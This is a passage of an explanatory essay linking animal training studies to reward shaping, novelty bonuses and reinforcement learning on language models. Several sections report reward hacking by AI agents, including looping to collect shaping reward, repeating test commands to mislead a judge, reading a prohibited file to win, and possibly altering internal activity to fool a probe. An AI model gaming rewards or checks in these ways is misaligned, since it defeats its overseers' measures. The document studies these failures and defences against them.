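*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows why the last potential has to be zero. Suppose an agent can end an episode in one of two states. The first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the second gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. An agent coming from a state with zero potential gets $100 + 10\gamma$ for entering the first and $1{,}000\gamma$ for entering the second, so it will prefer the second whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.1. If the designer sets both final potentials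 to zero, the choice is again between 100 and 0. The same rule applies when a time limit cuts an episode short, because the state where the agent stops is then the final state.

### Why shaping gives no reason to clean

Suppose the potential of Kelly's pool is minus one for every 60 cm² of litter in the water, with no discounting. A pool with one 600 cm² sheet has a potential of −10, and a clean pool has a potential of 0. If Kelly removes the sheet, she earns ten fish, as she did when the trainer rewarded her by net litter.

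At closing time, the potential has to become zero whatever state the pool is in. If Kelly has cleaned the pool, the potential is already zero and she gets no fish at this last step. If she has done nothing all day, the potential rises from −10 to 0 and she gets ten fish. She earns ten fish over the day either way, so the shaping rewards give her no reason to clean.

The designer therefore needs a base reward for the actual goal, such as 20 fish if the pool is clean at closing time. Cleaning now earns 30 fish in total and doing nothing earns 10, so the difference is 20, the same as without shaping. Shaping adds earlier feedback, because the dolphin gets some of the fish as soon as the litter leaves the water.

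Rewarding Kelly by net litter gave her a reason to clean because the rule left out the reward at closing time. Her total reward then depended on how clean the pool was at the end, so the rule served as a base reward even though it was written as a change in potential.

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent whose initial value estimates come from the potential makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping rewards. Potential-based shaping therefore works like a set of initial expectations. It saves time if those expectations are good, and experience gradually corrects them if they aren't.

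### What the theorem assumes

The guarantee covers only the best policy, which an agent may not reach in limited training. A misleading potential can slow learning so much that the agent never finds it. *RLVP* (2026) found that, for agents built on language models, a potential helps only if the agent can reach the states that raise it and the training algorithm limits how far the policy shifts.

The theorem needs extra conditions when a task has no fixed end. If rewards are discounted, the potential must be bounded. If they are not, Klassen's version assumes that every policy eventually reaches a final state from which no more reward is available. The designer also has to use the same discount factor for the shaping rewards as for the other rewards, or the terms in the sum will not cancel.

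In its basic form, the theorem covers potentials that depend only on the state. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the potential can also change during training without affecting the best policy. A bonus for a particular kind of action has no such guarantee. Ng and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any added reward not based on a potential may change the best policy. Such a reward may still be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to check.

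The theorem also takes the base reward as given, so potential-based shaping prevents the extra rewards from creating new exploits but doesn't remove exploits already in the base reward. If the trainer gives the dolphin the 20 fish at closing time for a pool that looks clean, hiding the paper earns them as surely as removing it, with or without shaping.

### Shaping rewards written by language models

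Engineers now sometimes ask a language model to write the shaping reward, and this can repeat the bicycle mistake. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, did this for agents in small grid worlds. In one, DoorKey, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One reward function from the language model gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles collecting this reward and finished the task about 5% of the time.

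Wang and colleagues then let the language model revise its reward functions up to three times. After each short trial run, the model received the results, along with a warning if they matched a known type of failure. The success rates below are averages over ten training runs.

| Task | No shaping | First attempt | After revision | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8×8 grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
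| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Shaping helped greatly on the first task, where an unshaped agent almost never succeeded. On the last two tasks, every kind of shaping did worse on average than the unshaped reward, although the LavaGap results varied widely between runs.

It is less clear that revision caused the improvement. The revising model also received a general list of mistakes to avoid. Success on DoorKey was still 87.6% when the model received the list and the results but no specific warnings, and it fell to 68.6% when the model received only the results. In a separate comparison, where first attempts got the same guidance as revisions, revising had no statistically reliable benefit in any of six tests.

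The reward-hacking warning was also unreliable. It appeared when the average shaped reward was above 0.5 but the agent succeeded less than 20% of the time. Removing the warning raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100% in a three-run test, which suggests it had been flagging useful rewards.

None of these reward functions had to be potential-based. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) propose using a language model's progress score as the potential, so that errors in the score cannot change which policy is best. They checked this in a three-state example with four sets of potentials, some up to 20 times larger than the ordinary rewards. The same policy was best in all four cases.

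This is a weak test, and it left out the correction that Grześ recommends, which is to set the potential of the final state to zero. With a potential of 1 in every state, Hounwanou and colleagues report a shaped return of 0.71 for the best policy. This equals $0.9 + 0.81 - 1$, where 0.9 is the original return and 0.81 is the discounted potential of the final state. If that potential had been −2, the agent would have done better never to finish. Their method avoids this failure because it uses only scores between 0 and 1, multiplied by a positive constant. They have not yet shown that it speeds up learning, and they do not claim that it outperforms other methods.

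### Exploits in language model training

Agents that write and run code can face an incentive much like Kelly's. *T1* (2026) describes an agent that works in a computer terminal and earns reward based on how many tests its work passes. The designers warn that this can encourage it to prolong a task just to pass more tests. They monitor how many turns it takes and try to remove exploitable tasks from training, but they still used the plain count of passed tests as the reward in their main run with a 122-billion-parameter model.

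In *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), a language model judges whether an agent has followed good working habits, such as fixing an error and trying again. The agent can mislead the judge by running the same test command several times, so the designers add automatic checks for empty or repeated commands. Each check can only subtract a point, so the agent cannot earn reward from the checks.

Another approach is to reward intermediate behaviour only when the final result is right. *OpenReward* (2025) trains a model that judges long answers and can search for evidence before deciding. The model earns a reward for using its tools only if its final judgement is correct. It searched too much when tool use was rewarded regardless of correctness, and too little when only the final judgement was rewarded.

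*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) applies the same condition to a bonus for varied solutions and also caps the bonus. Both limits are there because, although the bonus does not change the best policy, a model could still learn to collect it during training at the expense of correct answers.

*Tev* (2026) comes closest to rewarding the net amount of litter removed. It scores an agent's progress by comparing the files in its workspace with a hidden description of the correct result. The score rises as the agent completes parts of the task and falls if it destroys finished work, so undoing a step and repeating it gains nothing. Before using a task, the designers check that an untouched workspace scores zero, as do a set of deliberate attempts to game the score. These checks can only rule out exploits the designers thought to try.

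"Reward shaping" can also mean changing the scale of the main reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model trained on people's preferences scores a language model's answers. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) tested ways to stop the language model from exploiting that score, including a stronger penalty for drifting away from the original model. When the penalty's weight rose from 0.01 to 0.1, the score fell but the answers won comparisons more often. Lowering the ceiling on the reward had a similar effect, so past a certain point, higher scores came with worse answers.

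All these methods judge what the agent does or produces, but a designer can also reward or penalise what happens inside the model. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), a language model played a number game that it could win by reading a prohibited file or by noticing a pattern in the answers. The researchers trained a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, to recognise prohibited file access, and used its output to adjust the reward. This suppressed the cheating, and the effect carried over to chess puzzles. Discarding the attempts that used the file did not reliably work.

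The probe's output is itself a proxy, and a model might learn to change its internal activity without changing its behaviour. One version of the method guards against this by running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model.

### New toys for the institute's dolphins

*Is Enrichment Always Enriching and How Would You Know?* (Lyn, Bahe and colleagues, 2020) presents data from the Institute for Marine Mammal Studies on enrichment, which means changing an animal's surroundings to improve its welfare. A common aim of enrichment is to reduce circle swimming, in which an animal repeatedly laps the pool. Many keepers regard circle swimming as a sign of poor welfare, although researchers disagree about whether it is.

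In the first experiment, two older dolphins got new objects and activities in alternate weeks. Both swam in more varied ways during the week with the strangest objects, which included large blocks of ice. They also spent less of their time in the pool where staff had put the objects, with one dropping from 70% to 49% and the other from 76% to 61%.

The second experiment followed Apollo, a male about three years old. On some days, staff put a new toy in the pool, and on others Apollo chose between two new toys by touching one. Observers recorded his behaviour in 150 one-minute intervals under each condition.

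| Intervals with each behaviour | Standard toys | New toy, no choice | New toy, Apollo's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied swimming | 95 | 109 | 137 |
| Social activity | 82 | 57 | 27 |
| Play with the new toys | – | 53 | 17 |

Letting Apollo choose his toys was the best option for varied swimming, but he played much less with the toys he had chosen, and social activity was at its lowest. The fall in social activity is hard to interpret because the category included chasing, fleeing and raking another dolphin with the teeth, as well as friendly contact. Each condition lasted only five days, and the four dolphins in the pool had been swimming together for only about two weeks.

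Another young dolphin, Chance, sometimes got between Apollo and his toys. He did this most often when Apollo had chosen the toys, and never with the standard toys. Lyn and colleagues suggest that choice might work better if all the dolphins could choose, instead of only the youngest.

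## Dolphins rewarded for doing something new

A trainer can shape only what an animal already does, so shaping stalls when the animal keeps repeating itself. In the 1960s, trainers at Sea Life Park, an oceanarium in Hawaii, found a solution almost by accident. They stopped rewarding a dolphin for what she had done in earlier sessions, and she began to produce movements they had never seen. RL agents have a similar problem. An agent that repeats what already earns reward may miss something much better, so researchers give agents extra reward for novelty.

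### Malia's public shows

*The Creative Dolphin Climbs the Semiotic Scaffolding* (Guddemi, 2023) retells the story from a memoir by Karen Pryor, the park's head trainer. Pryor and a colleague thought their shows had become too polished, so they decided to demonstrate the first step of training, in which a trainer picks out something the animal does spontaneously and rewards it. They let in Malia, a trained rough-toothed dolphin, and gave her no cue. She slapped her tail on the water, as dolphins often do when frustrated, and got a fish. She kept slapping for the rest of the show.

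At the next show, the trainers didn't reward slapping. Malia eventually threw herself out of the water and landed on her side, and they rewarded that instead. They picked a different behaviour each time, and after 14 shows in three days they had almost run out of ordinary dolphin behaviour to reward. In the fifteenth show, Malia got up speed, rolled onto her back and coasted about 15 feet with her tail in the air. Over the following weeks she leapt upside down, swam in corkscrews and, according to Pryor and Chase, drew long lines in the silt on the tank floor with the tip of her back fin.

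### The planned repeat with Hou

The anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who worked at the neighbouring research institute, urged the trainers to repeat the procedure with another dolphin and record it properly. Pryor, Haag and O'Reilly published the results in *The Creative Porpoise* (1969). The second dolphin was Hou, a young female of the same species with little training. The trainer and two observers, one above the water and one at the tank's glass wall, wore headsets, and a single tape recorded their comments and the trainer's whistle. The team transcribed the tapes in 15-second intervals. The 32 or 33 sessions (Pryor and Chase give both figures) lasted from a few minutes to half an hour each.

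The plan was to reward a new type of behaviour in each session. The trainers counted any movement that was not part of the dolphin's normal swimming as a behaviour. To judge whether a behaviour was new, they relied on their knowledge of dolphins and of what Hou had done before.

Hou was much less inventive than Malia at first, and usually opened a session with whatever had earned fish in the last one. Early on, the trainers stopped rewarding her for porpoising (leaping smoothly out of the water and back in). She leapt in front of the trainer, entered the water upside down, righted herself and swam in a large circle back to the trainer. She repeated this circuit 25 times in 12.5 minutes, then stopped and laid her head against the edge of the pool at the trainer's feet, which the trainer rewarded.

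The trainers often broke their own plan. They shaped some behaviours step by step to interrupt the circling, and sometimes rewarded an old behaviour so it would not disappear. They also threw Hou fish she had not earned, without blowing the whistle, because they feared she would stop working with them.

In session 15, Hou tried three old behaviours without success, went back to circling, and slapped her tail. The trainer rewarded the slap, and she did it 17 times around the tank. Session 16 began ten minutes later. Hou became very active as soon as the trainer appeared, and produced eight kinds of behaviour. Four were new: a mid-air roll (which she did 44 times), an upside-down tail slap, a sideways swipe of the tail and a spin in the air. She continued to produce new behaviours in later sessions, and training ended when the behaviours had become so complex that the trainers struggled to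 distinguish and describe them.

Both dolphins stayed inventive outside the sessions, which inconvenienced the staff. They opened gates and let each other out, Hou learned to jump the partitions between tanks, and Malia once slid across six feet of wet pavement to tap a trainer on the ankle.

### What the fish reinforced

Behaviour analysts have often cited the study as showing that a trainer can reinforce novelty itself. Holth (2012) re-examined the original report in *The Creative Porpoise Revisited* and concluded that it leaves this claim questionable. The unearned fish and the rewards for old behaviour are obvious problems. Even in sessions that followed the plan, Hou got most of her fish for repeating one movement. The fish may have reinforced only that movement, and the lack of fish for it in the next session may have led her to produce a new one.

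This rival explanation rests on a well-established effect. When a reward stops, behaviour usually becomes more variable for a while before it declines. A trainer who withholds fish for every old behaviour will therefore see more variety and can reward whatever is new, even if the dolphin learns nothing about novelty.

Bateson thought that Hou had learned a more abstract rule, that no two sessions reward the same behaviour. Hou could have learned this only from a series of sessions. The start of session 16 gives Bateson's view some support, because Hou offered new movements before the trainer had much time to withhold rewards. But she had been through extinction many times by then, most recently in session 15. The study had no comparison dolphin that lost its rewards just as often but could regain them without doing anything new. Such a comparison would have helped to separate the explanations.

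Pryor and Chase accept that withholding reward (extinction) provokes new behaviour and lets the animal learn what no longer works, but they warn that the distress of going too long without reward may suppress the inventiveness the trainer wants. They suggest other methods, such as putting a strange object in front of the animal and rewarding each different response to it in quick succession. If these methods work as well as Pryor and Chase report, extinction cannot be the only source of variety, but the evidence for them is mostly trainers' experience.

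### Pigeons and the requirement to vary

Laboratory researchers have studied the question with simpler behaviour. In a typical experiment, a pigeon makes sequences of four or eight pecks on a left and a right key. Under a "lag 5" rule, it gets food only if the sequence differs from each of the last five. Page and Neuringer showed in 1985 that pigeons vary their sequences widely under such rules. When the birds then received food and timeouts in the same pattern as before, regardless of what they pecked, they became more repetitive. Many psychologists concluded that reward can reinforce variability directly, just as it can reinforce pecking faster or harder.

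*A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension* (Nergaard and Holth, 2020) disputes this. In the comparison condition, a bird could peck the same sequence every time and get food now and then, so no particular sequence went through extinction. Under the lag rule, a sequence that has just earned food stops earning it until the bird does something else. Nergaard and Holth call this "direct extinction of repetition" and argue that it produces the variety, while food only maintains whatever new sequence appears.

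Their objection to the comparison is sound, because the comparison rules out the overall amount of lost food as the cause but not the loss of food for specific responses. Some of their other evidence is more ambiguous. They point out that pigeons satisfy a variability rule more easily with longer sequences, which are normally harder to learn, but chance alone would produce this result. A bird pecking at random would meet a lag 5 rule 72% of the time with four-peck sequences ($(15/16)^5$) and 98% of the time with eight-peck sequences ($(255/256)^5$).

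Better evidence for their view is that rats that had just earned food under a variability rule tended to start the next sequence on the lever they had last pressed, while rats that had just got a timeout tended to switch. Food still made the last response more likely, even though the rule required variety. Evidence against their view comes from a session under a lag 5 rule that ended with food for every sequence, which left no extinction to drive the variety. Nergaard and Holth reply that animals can learn to cycle through a few sequences when the rule is lenient, and that extinction could have mattered while they were learning to do so.

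In 1997, Manabe, Staddon and Cleaveland applied a similar rule to budgerigar calls. A computer gave food when a call differed enough from up to three previous calls. The birds mostly altered and recombined calls they already had, but one met the requirement by pecking the wall of the chamber. Pryor and Chase cite this bird as evidence that real novelty can emerge when a rule demands only variety. The pecking was also a case of reward hacking, because the experimenters wanted calls but the computer was measuring sound.

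### Dolphins with an "innovate" cue

Many trainers now teach dolphins a hand signal that means, roughly, "do something you haven't done yet". The usual rule is easier than Hou's, since the dolphin can use any behaviour it knows as long as it hasn't used it in that session. Kuczaj and Eskelinen (2014), in *The “Creative Dolphin” Revisited*, trained three males in Florida this way. The dolphins needed 69 to 74 sessions to reach the standard of at least three behaviours without a repeat in four consecutive sessions. In tests, the best of them, Leo, averaged 9.6 behaviours before the trial ended, and his longest run was 24.

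One common strategy was to add to the previous behaviour. A dolphin might vocalise, then vocalise while swimming in a circle, then do both while spitting water. Kuczaj and Eskelinen describe the task as more a test of memory than of creativity, because the dolphin must remember what it has already done. All three dolphins also produced some behaviours that trainers had never rewarded, though this is a lower standard of novelty than producing behaviours nobody had seen.

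Lawrence, Borger-Turner and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the Effects of Applied Learning Principles on the “Create” Response*, filmed the same three dolphins in 119 trials each and applied the higher standard. Of 2,547 responses, the only novel ones were some vocalisations by two of the dolphins. The animals relied heavily on a few behaviours that earned the most fish in these trials, and two of them never used a high-energy behaviour such as a leap. Forbidding repetition made the dolphins vary their behaviour, but mostly by using behaviours already in their repertoire.

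The largest of these studies, *Training the Concept of Innovate in Dolphins (Tursiops truncatus) Is Both Creative* (Yeater, Dudzinski and colleagues, 2024), tested 12 dolphins in Honduras. During training, a dolphin got more fish for a behaviour very unlike its earlier ones, such as a jump after a vocalisation, and less for a similar one. In tests, every correct response earned about the same amount. On average, 47% of test responses were correct, and the dolphins performed 3.4 different behaviours before repeating one. Eight of the 12 had known the cue for more than five years. Several dolphins nevertheless invented behaviours. *An Analysis of Innovate Training in Bottlenose Dolphins (Tursiops truncatus)* (Van Steyn, Koepke and Reiss, 2019) reports that two dolphins at the National Aquarium in Baltimore also did so, although their trainers had asked only for something different.

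### Novelty bonuses in RL

An RL program can keep the record that a dolphin has to carry in memory. In the simplest method, it counts how often the agent has visited each state and adds a bonus to the reward:

$$r^{+}(s) = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s)}},$$

where $N(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$, including the current one, and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus.

Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and an agent can enter one of two rooms. The familiar room gives a reward of 0.3 per visit, and the agent has been there about 100 times, so the bonus adds 0.1 for a total of 0.4. The new room gives no reward of its own, but the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.41 on the sixth. On the seventh it falls to 0.38, so from then on the familiar room is better unless the agent has found something rewarding in the new one. Hou's trainers used a much more abrupt rule, fully rewarding a behaviour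 throughout one session and normally not rewarding it at all in the next. A bonus that fades gradually never causes that kind of extinction.

Counting visits to each state fails when the agent almost never sees the same state twice, as in a video game where every different screen is a separate state. Bellemare and colleagues (2016) instead estimated counts from how familiar each screen looked. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, their agent reached 15 rooms in 50 million frames of play, while the same agent without a bonus reached two. Badia and colleagues (2020) combined a bonus for states that were new in the current episode with one for states that were new over all of training. Dolphins given the "innovate" cue are rewarded for the first kind of novelty, while Hou's trainers were looking for the second.

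### The noisy television

Another approach rewards the agent for surprise. The agent learns to predict what it will see next, and its bonus is the size of its prediction error. In an unfamiliar corridor the error starts high and falls as the agent learns the layout, so the agent moves on.

This fails when something is inherently unpredictable. Suppose a screen shows 0 or 1 at random. The best prediction is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 every time, so the squared error stays at 0.25 however long the agent watches. Once the corridors are familiar, the screen gives the largest remaining bonus. Burda and colleagues (2018) tested this by putting a television in a simulated maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. With the television there, the agent took far longer to learn to reach the goal.

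In separate work the same year, Burda and colleagues avoided part of the problem by changing what the agent predicts. A network with fixed random weights converts each screen into a set of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce them. The agent's bonus is the second network's error, which is large for unfamiliar screens and shrinks with repetition, even if the screens appear in random order. A television with 20 channels soon stops producing a bonus, though one that kept showing entirely new pictures could produce it for much longer. Hou's observers did not have this problem, since they would probably have logged any amount of random thrashing as a single behaviour.

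### Loss of variety in language models

RL on language models tends to reduce variety, because it makes rewarded answers more likely and so leaves less probability for everything else. Cui and colleagues measured this in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025). Entropy here means how widely the model spreads its choice of the next word. In their runs without any countermeasure, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first twelfth of training. Performance $R$ followed entropy $H$ closely:

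$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given model and training set. The formula implies a ceiling of $b - a$, which the model reaches when its entropy runs out. Cui and colleagues then limited the updates to words that were already likely and were receiving strong credit. This raised average scores by 2.0 points for a model with 7 billion parameters and 6.4 points for one with 32 billion.

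The loss of variety matters most when a model can try a problem many times. A model with a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems will almost certainly solve nearly all of them if it gets 100 attempts at each. If training makes it certain to solve seven and unable to solve the other three, its success rate on a single attempt rises from 5% to 70%, but extra attempts no longer help. Yue and colleagues (2025) found a milder version of this pattern in real models. RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models did better with many, by about nine points in one comparison at 128 attempts. Liu and colleagues (2025) found that this pattern can be avoided. They trained a small model for much longer on more varied tasks, with measures to keep its entropy up, and it solved some problems that the original model failed however often it tried.

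Song, Kempe and Munos, in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025), applied the count-based bonus to language models by counting final answers. A maths problem may have endless written solutions, but a model usually gives only a limited number of different final answers. They found that training narrowed the model's answers even on problems it had not yet solved. A bonus for rare answers helped the model solve more of the training problems, but the gain did not reliably carry over to new problems until they also penalised answers the model had already given often. This fits Nergaard and Holth's emphasis on discouraging repetition, although a policy update and extinction in a pigeon are different processes.

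A bonus for rare answers can also reward bad ones. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li and colleagues (2025) multiplied an answer's quality score by a measure of how much it differed from the model's other answers, so that a strange but worthless answer received little reward. A trained classifier judged whether two answers meant the same thing, because counting different words would reward rephrasing. Compared with training on quality alone, the method improved both quality and variety in open-ended writing, and raised success rates on competition maths whether the model had one attempt or many.

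Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, used a language model to sort attempts by strategy and gave more credit to correct solutions that used an unusual one. On maths, physics and medical questions, this improved results over many attempts without lowering success on the first. Because the reward depends on the sorting, a model could still learn to make one strategy look like several, much as the budgerigar got its food without varying its calls.

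## The Brelands' animals that drifted back to instinct

Hou's trainers stopped rewarding old behaviour so that the dolphin would try something new, but Keller and Marian Breland's animals abandoned behaviour that was still earning them food. The couple had studied under Skinner, and in 1947, according to CattleDog Publishing, they opened Animal Behavior Enterprises, which trained animals for television, trade shows and tourist attractions. By the time Breland and Breland (1961) published *The Misbehavior of Organisms*, they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. The paper describes what the Brelands named instinctive drift, in which animals learned a task and then slipped into feeding behaviour typical of their species, even though this delayed the food or lost it.

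### Pigs, a raccoon and chickens

The pigs had to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank several feet away, usually four or five coins for each reward. They started with one coin close to the bank, learned quickly, and at first ran back and forth eagerly. After weeks or months, they began to drop each coin on the way, push it along the ground with their snouts, toss it in the air and drop it again. This happened with many pigs, and the problem grew worse every day. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins about six feet.

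The Brelands suspected that the pigs were not hungry enough, so they made the animals much hungrier. The rooting grew stronger anyway, until one pig worked too slowly to earn enough food for the day.

The raccoon had trouble sooner. It easily learned to pick up a coin, but when the Brelands required it to drop the coin into a metal box, it rubbed the coin against the inside, pulled it back out and clutched it for several seconds before letting go. When they required two coins, the raccoon spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing and dipping brought no reward, yet they got worse, and the Brelands gave up on the exhibit.

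Chickens caused trouble in three exhibits:

- **The platform.** Each bird only had to stand on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds. More than half began to scratch at it vigorously, and about another quarter developed other habits, such as pecking at spots.
- **The toy capsules.** Birds had to peck plastic capsules off the end of a slide. Most learned this, but about 20% began to drag the capsules into the cage and pound them on the floor. The trouble usually started only when the capsules began to roll down the slide, after the birds had learned with stationary ones.
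- **The baseball game.** Birds pulled a loop to swing a small bat, with a cage between them and the field. When the Brelands removed the cage to take photographs, well-trained birds chased the ball all over the field, although they had never been able to reach it before and never got food for chasing it.

Skinner's explanation for the scratching was that food may strengthen whatever an animal happens to be doing when it arrives, even if the behavior did not produce the food. The Brelands accepted that this might account for the scratching birds, which still got their food on time. It does not easily account for the pigs, because carrying the coin straight to the bank would have brought food much sooner than rooting did.

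These cases are good evidence that drift happens, but they are little help in estimating how often. The Brelands picked them "more or less at random" from a large number of failures, not from all the animals they had trained. They had no comparison groups, and they didn't report how many pigs there were or how many never drifted. They did not think the failures discredited training with rewards. In a 2001 interview quoted by CattleDog Publishing, Marian said that some behaviour analysts, at first including Skinner, wrongly thought the paper abandoned operant conditioning, the use of consequences to change behaviour.

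### How a coin comes to stand for food

Later researchers explained drift by combining two kinds of learning. The pig learns that carrying the coin to the bank earns food. It also learns that coins are followed by food, which psychologists call Pavlovian learning. A signal of food can evoke feeding behaviour even when that behaviour doesn't help. Pigs find food by rooting, so the coin makes the pig root.

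Experiments with pigeons support this account. *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* (Dayan, Niv and colleagues, 2006) describes a 1968 study in which Brown and Jenkins lit a key shortly before giving pigeons food. The pigeons came to peck the key, although the food arrived whether they pecked or not. This procedure, called autoshaping, produced reliable pecking faster than rewarding the birds only when they pecked.

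A year later, Williams and Williams cancelled the food on any trial in which the bird pecked the key. The pigeons pecked less but did not stop, so they lost food they could have had by waiting. Accidental reward cannot explain the continued pecking, because food never followed a peck.

The signal can also affect the form of the behaviour, which seems to depend on what the signal is as well as on what it predicts. Jenkins and Moore showed in 1973 that when a key signalled grain, pigeons pecked it with the quick, open-beaked movement they use for eating, and when it signalled water, they pressed it much as they drink, as if the key were the food or water itself. But when Timberlake and Grant used a live rat as the signal for food in 1975, other rats approached and sniffed it but did not try to eat it, so animals do not always treat a signal as the reward it predicts.

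Two experiments with ball bearings came closer to the Brelands' exhibits. In 1978 Boakes and colleagues taught rats to drop a bearing down a hole for food, and the rats began to mouth it, paw at it and pull it back before letting go. In 1982 Timberlake, Wahl and King rolled bearings through a rat's chamber and then delivered food. The rats did not have to touch the bearings to get the food, but they seized, carried and gnawed them, which could delay their meal. They did this much less when the bearings did not predict food. A small rolling object may resemble prey, which would also explain why the chickens attacked capsules only once they moved.

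### A model of behaviour that costs reward

Ordinary RL does not predict any of this. An RL agent that loses reward by pecking should learn to stop, since to the algorithm a peck is just one action among others. Dayan and colleagues therefore added a separate pull towards pecking that grows with the amount of food the bird expects. In the version where pecking cancels the food, the bird waits with probability

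$$p = \sigma\big(\mu\,[(1-\omega)(q_{\text{wait}} - q_{\text{peck}}) - \omega v]\big).$$

The $q$ terms are the learned values of waiting and pecking, $v$ is the food the bird expects on each trial, and $\mu$ sets how strongly the bird favours the better option. The weight $\omega$ sets the strength of the Pavlovian pull, and when it is zero the bird is an ordinary RL agent.

After long training, waiting is worth 1 and pecking is worth 0. The bird gets food only when it waits, so $v$ equals $p$, and the formula becomes $p = \sigma(\mu[1 - \omega - \omega p])$. With $\mu = 5$, it gives these results:

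| Weight of the Pavlovian pull | Trials on which the bird waits and gets food |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.2 | 95% |
| 0.67 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 38% |

In the last row, the bird has learned that waiting brings food and pecking does not, but it still pecks most of the time. More training would not help, because its value estimates are already right.

The model may also explain why hunger made the pigs worse. If hunger doubles the value of food, a bird with a Pavlovian weight of 0.8 waits on 34% of trials instead of 38%, while one with a weight of 0.2 waits on almost all of them. Greater hunger strengthens both the learned preference and the Pavlovian pull, so it improves performance when the pull is weak and worsens it when the pull is strong. This calculation assumes that hunger changes both at once, but Dayan and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether hunger affects Pavlovian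 values directly.

The same conflict can appear when an animal has to find its way to food. The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler put food behind a curved fence. Dogs released some distance away ran around the fence, while dogs released close to the food ran straight towards it and got stuck at the fence. In another experiment, chicks could not learn to run away from food when that was the only way to reach it. In simulations by Dayan and colleagues, an agent heading for food in a maze turned aside towards a light that had signalled food before. When this tendency was given a large enough weight, the agent went to the light first from almost anywhere.

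The model does not explain why the pigs worked well for weeks before drifting. Dayan and colleagues suggest that an animal early in training can see that rooting delays the food. With long practice, control passes to habit, as in the rats that kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted, and a Pavlovian response may disrupt a habit more easily. They did not test this, but they propose doing so by damaging the brain areas that support each kind of control. The idea fits the pigs better than the raccoon, which struggled as soon as the box was introduced.

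### What trainers change

Making the animal hungrier can strengthen the competing behaviour, so changing the task usually works better. The Brelands put the baseball cage back, which kept the chickens away from the ball. They turned the platform exhibit into a "dancing chicken" by adding a loop that the bird pulled to start a tune. The bird still only had to stand on the platform for 15 seconds, but it might make more than 10,000 unnecessary scratches in a three-hour day.

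If drift occurs because an object that signals food evokes feeding behaviour, a trainer can change the object, its movement or the reinforcer. The object should not resemble the animal's food or be easy to treat as food. The Brelands mention porpoises and whales that swallowed the balls and inner tubes they were supposed to handle, which a trainer could prevent by using something too large to swallow. Changing the movement could also help, since the capsules caused little trouble while they stayed still. Changing the reinforcer could help because an object that predicts play or touch should be less likely to evoke feeding. The Brelands did not explain how to overcome most of their failures or compare remedies, so these rules rest more on the theory and trainers' practice than on tests.

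### Random rewards for language models

A language model also starts reinforcement learning (RL) with strong tendencies, because pretraining has taught it many ways of writing and solving problems. In 2025, researchers found that RL can strengthen some of these tendencies even when the reward contains no useful information.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, with five kinds of reward. The model scored 49.4% before this training on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

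| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing, as rewards were random | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in a box | 13.8 |

Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models mostly gained little or got worse when the reward was random or wrong, and did better when it was informative.

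Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code. Before RL, the model did this in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. It was right 61% of the time with code and 28% without. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 96%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, that change would have added about 10 points, roughly half the gain. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" added 15 points without any training. The same opening lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

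It is harder to explain how random rewards could favour code at all, since on average they push each answer up as often as down. Shao and colleagues pointed to clipping, a common safeguard that limits how far one round of updates can change the probability of each word. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a limit of 20% either way. A word at 50% can reach either limit, at 40% or 60%, and with random rewards clipping tends to push it back from both. For a word at 85%, the upper limit would be 102%, which it can never reach, so clipping can only push it back up. Words that the model already favours would therefore tend to become more likely.

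Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of words, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Shao and colleagues had found no reliable improvement without clipping, although some of their runs improved by chance. Chen and colleagues found that clipping made the model's answers less varied, but less variety did not always come with higher accuracy.

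### Memorised answers

Another possibility is that the Qwen models had seen the test problems in pretraining. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a test published after the Qwen model, Qwen completed none. If so, training with random rewards might mainly have helped the model retrieve memorised answers.

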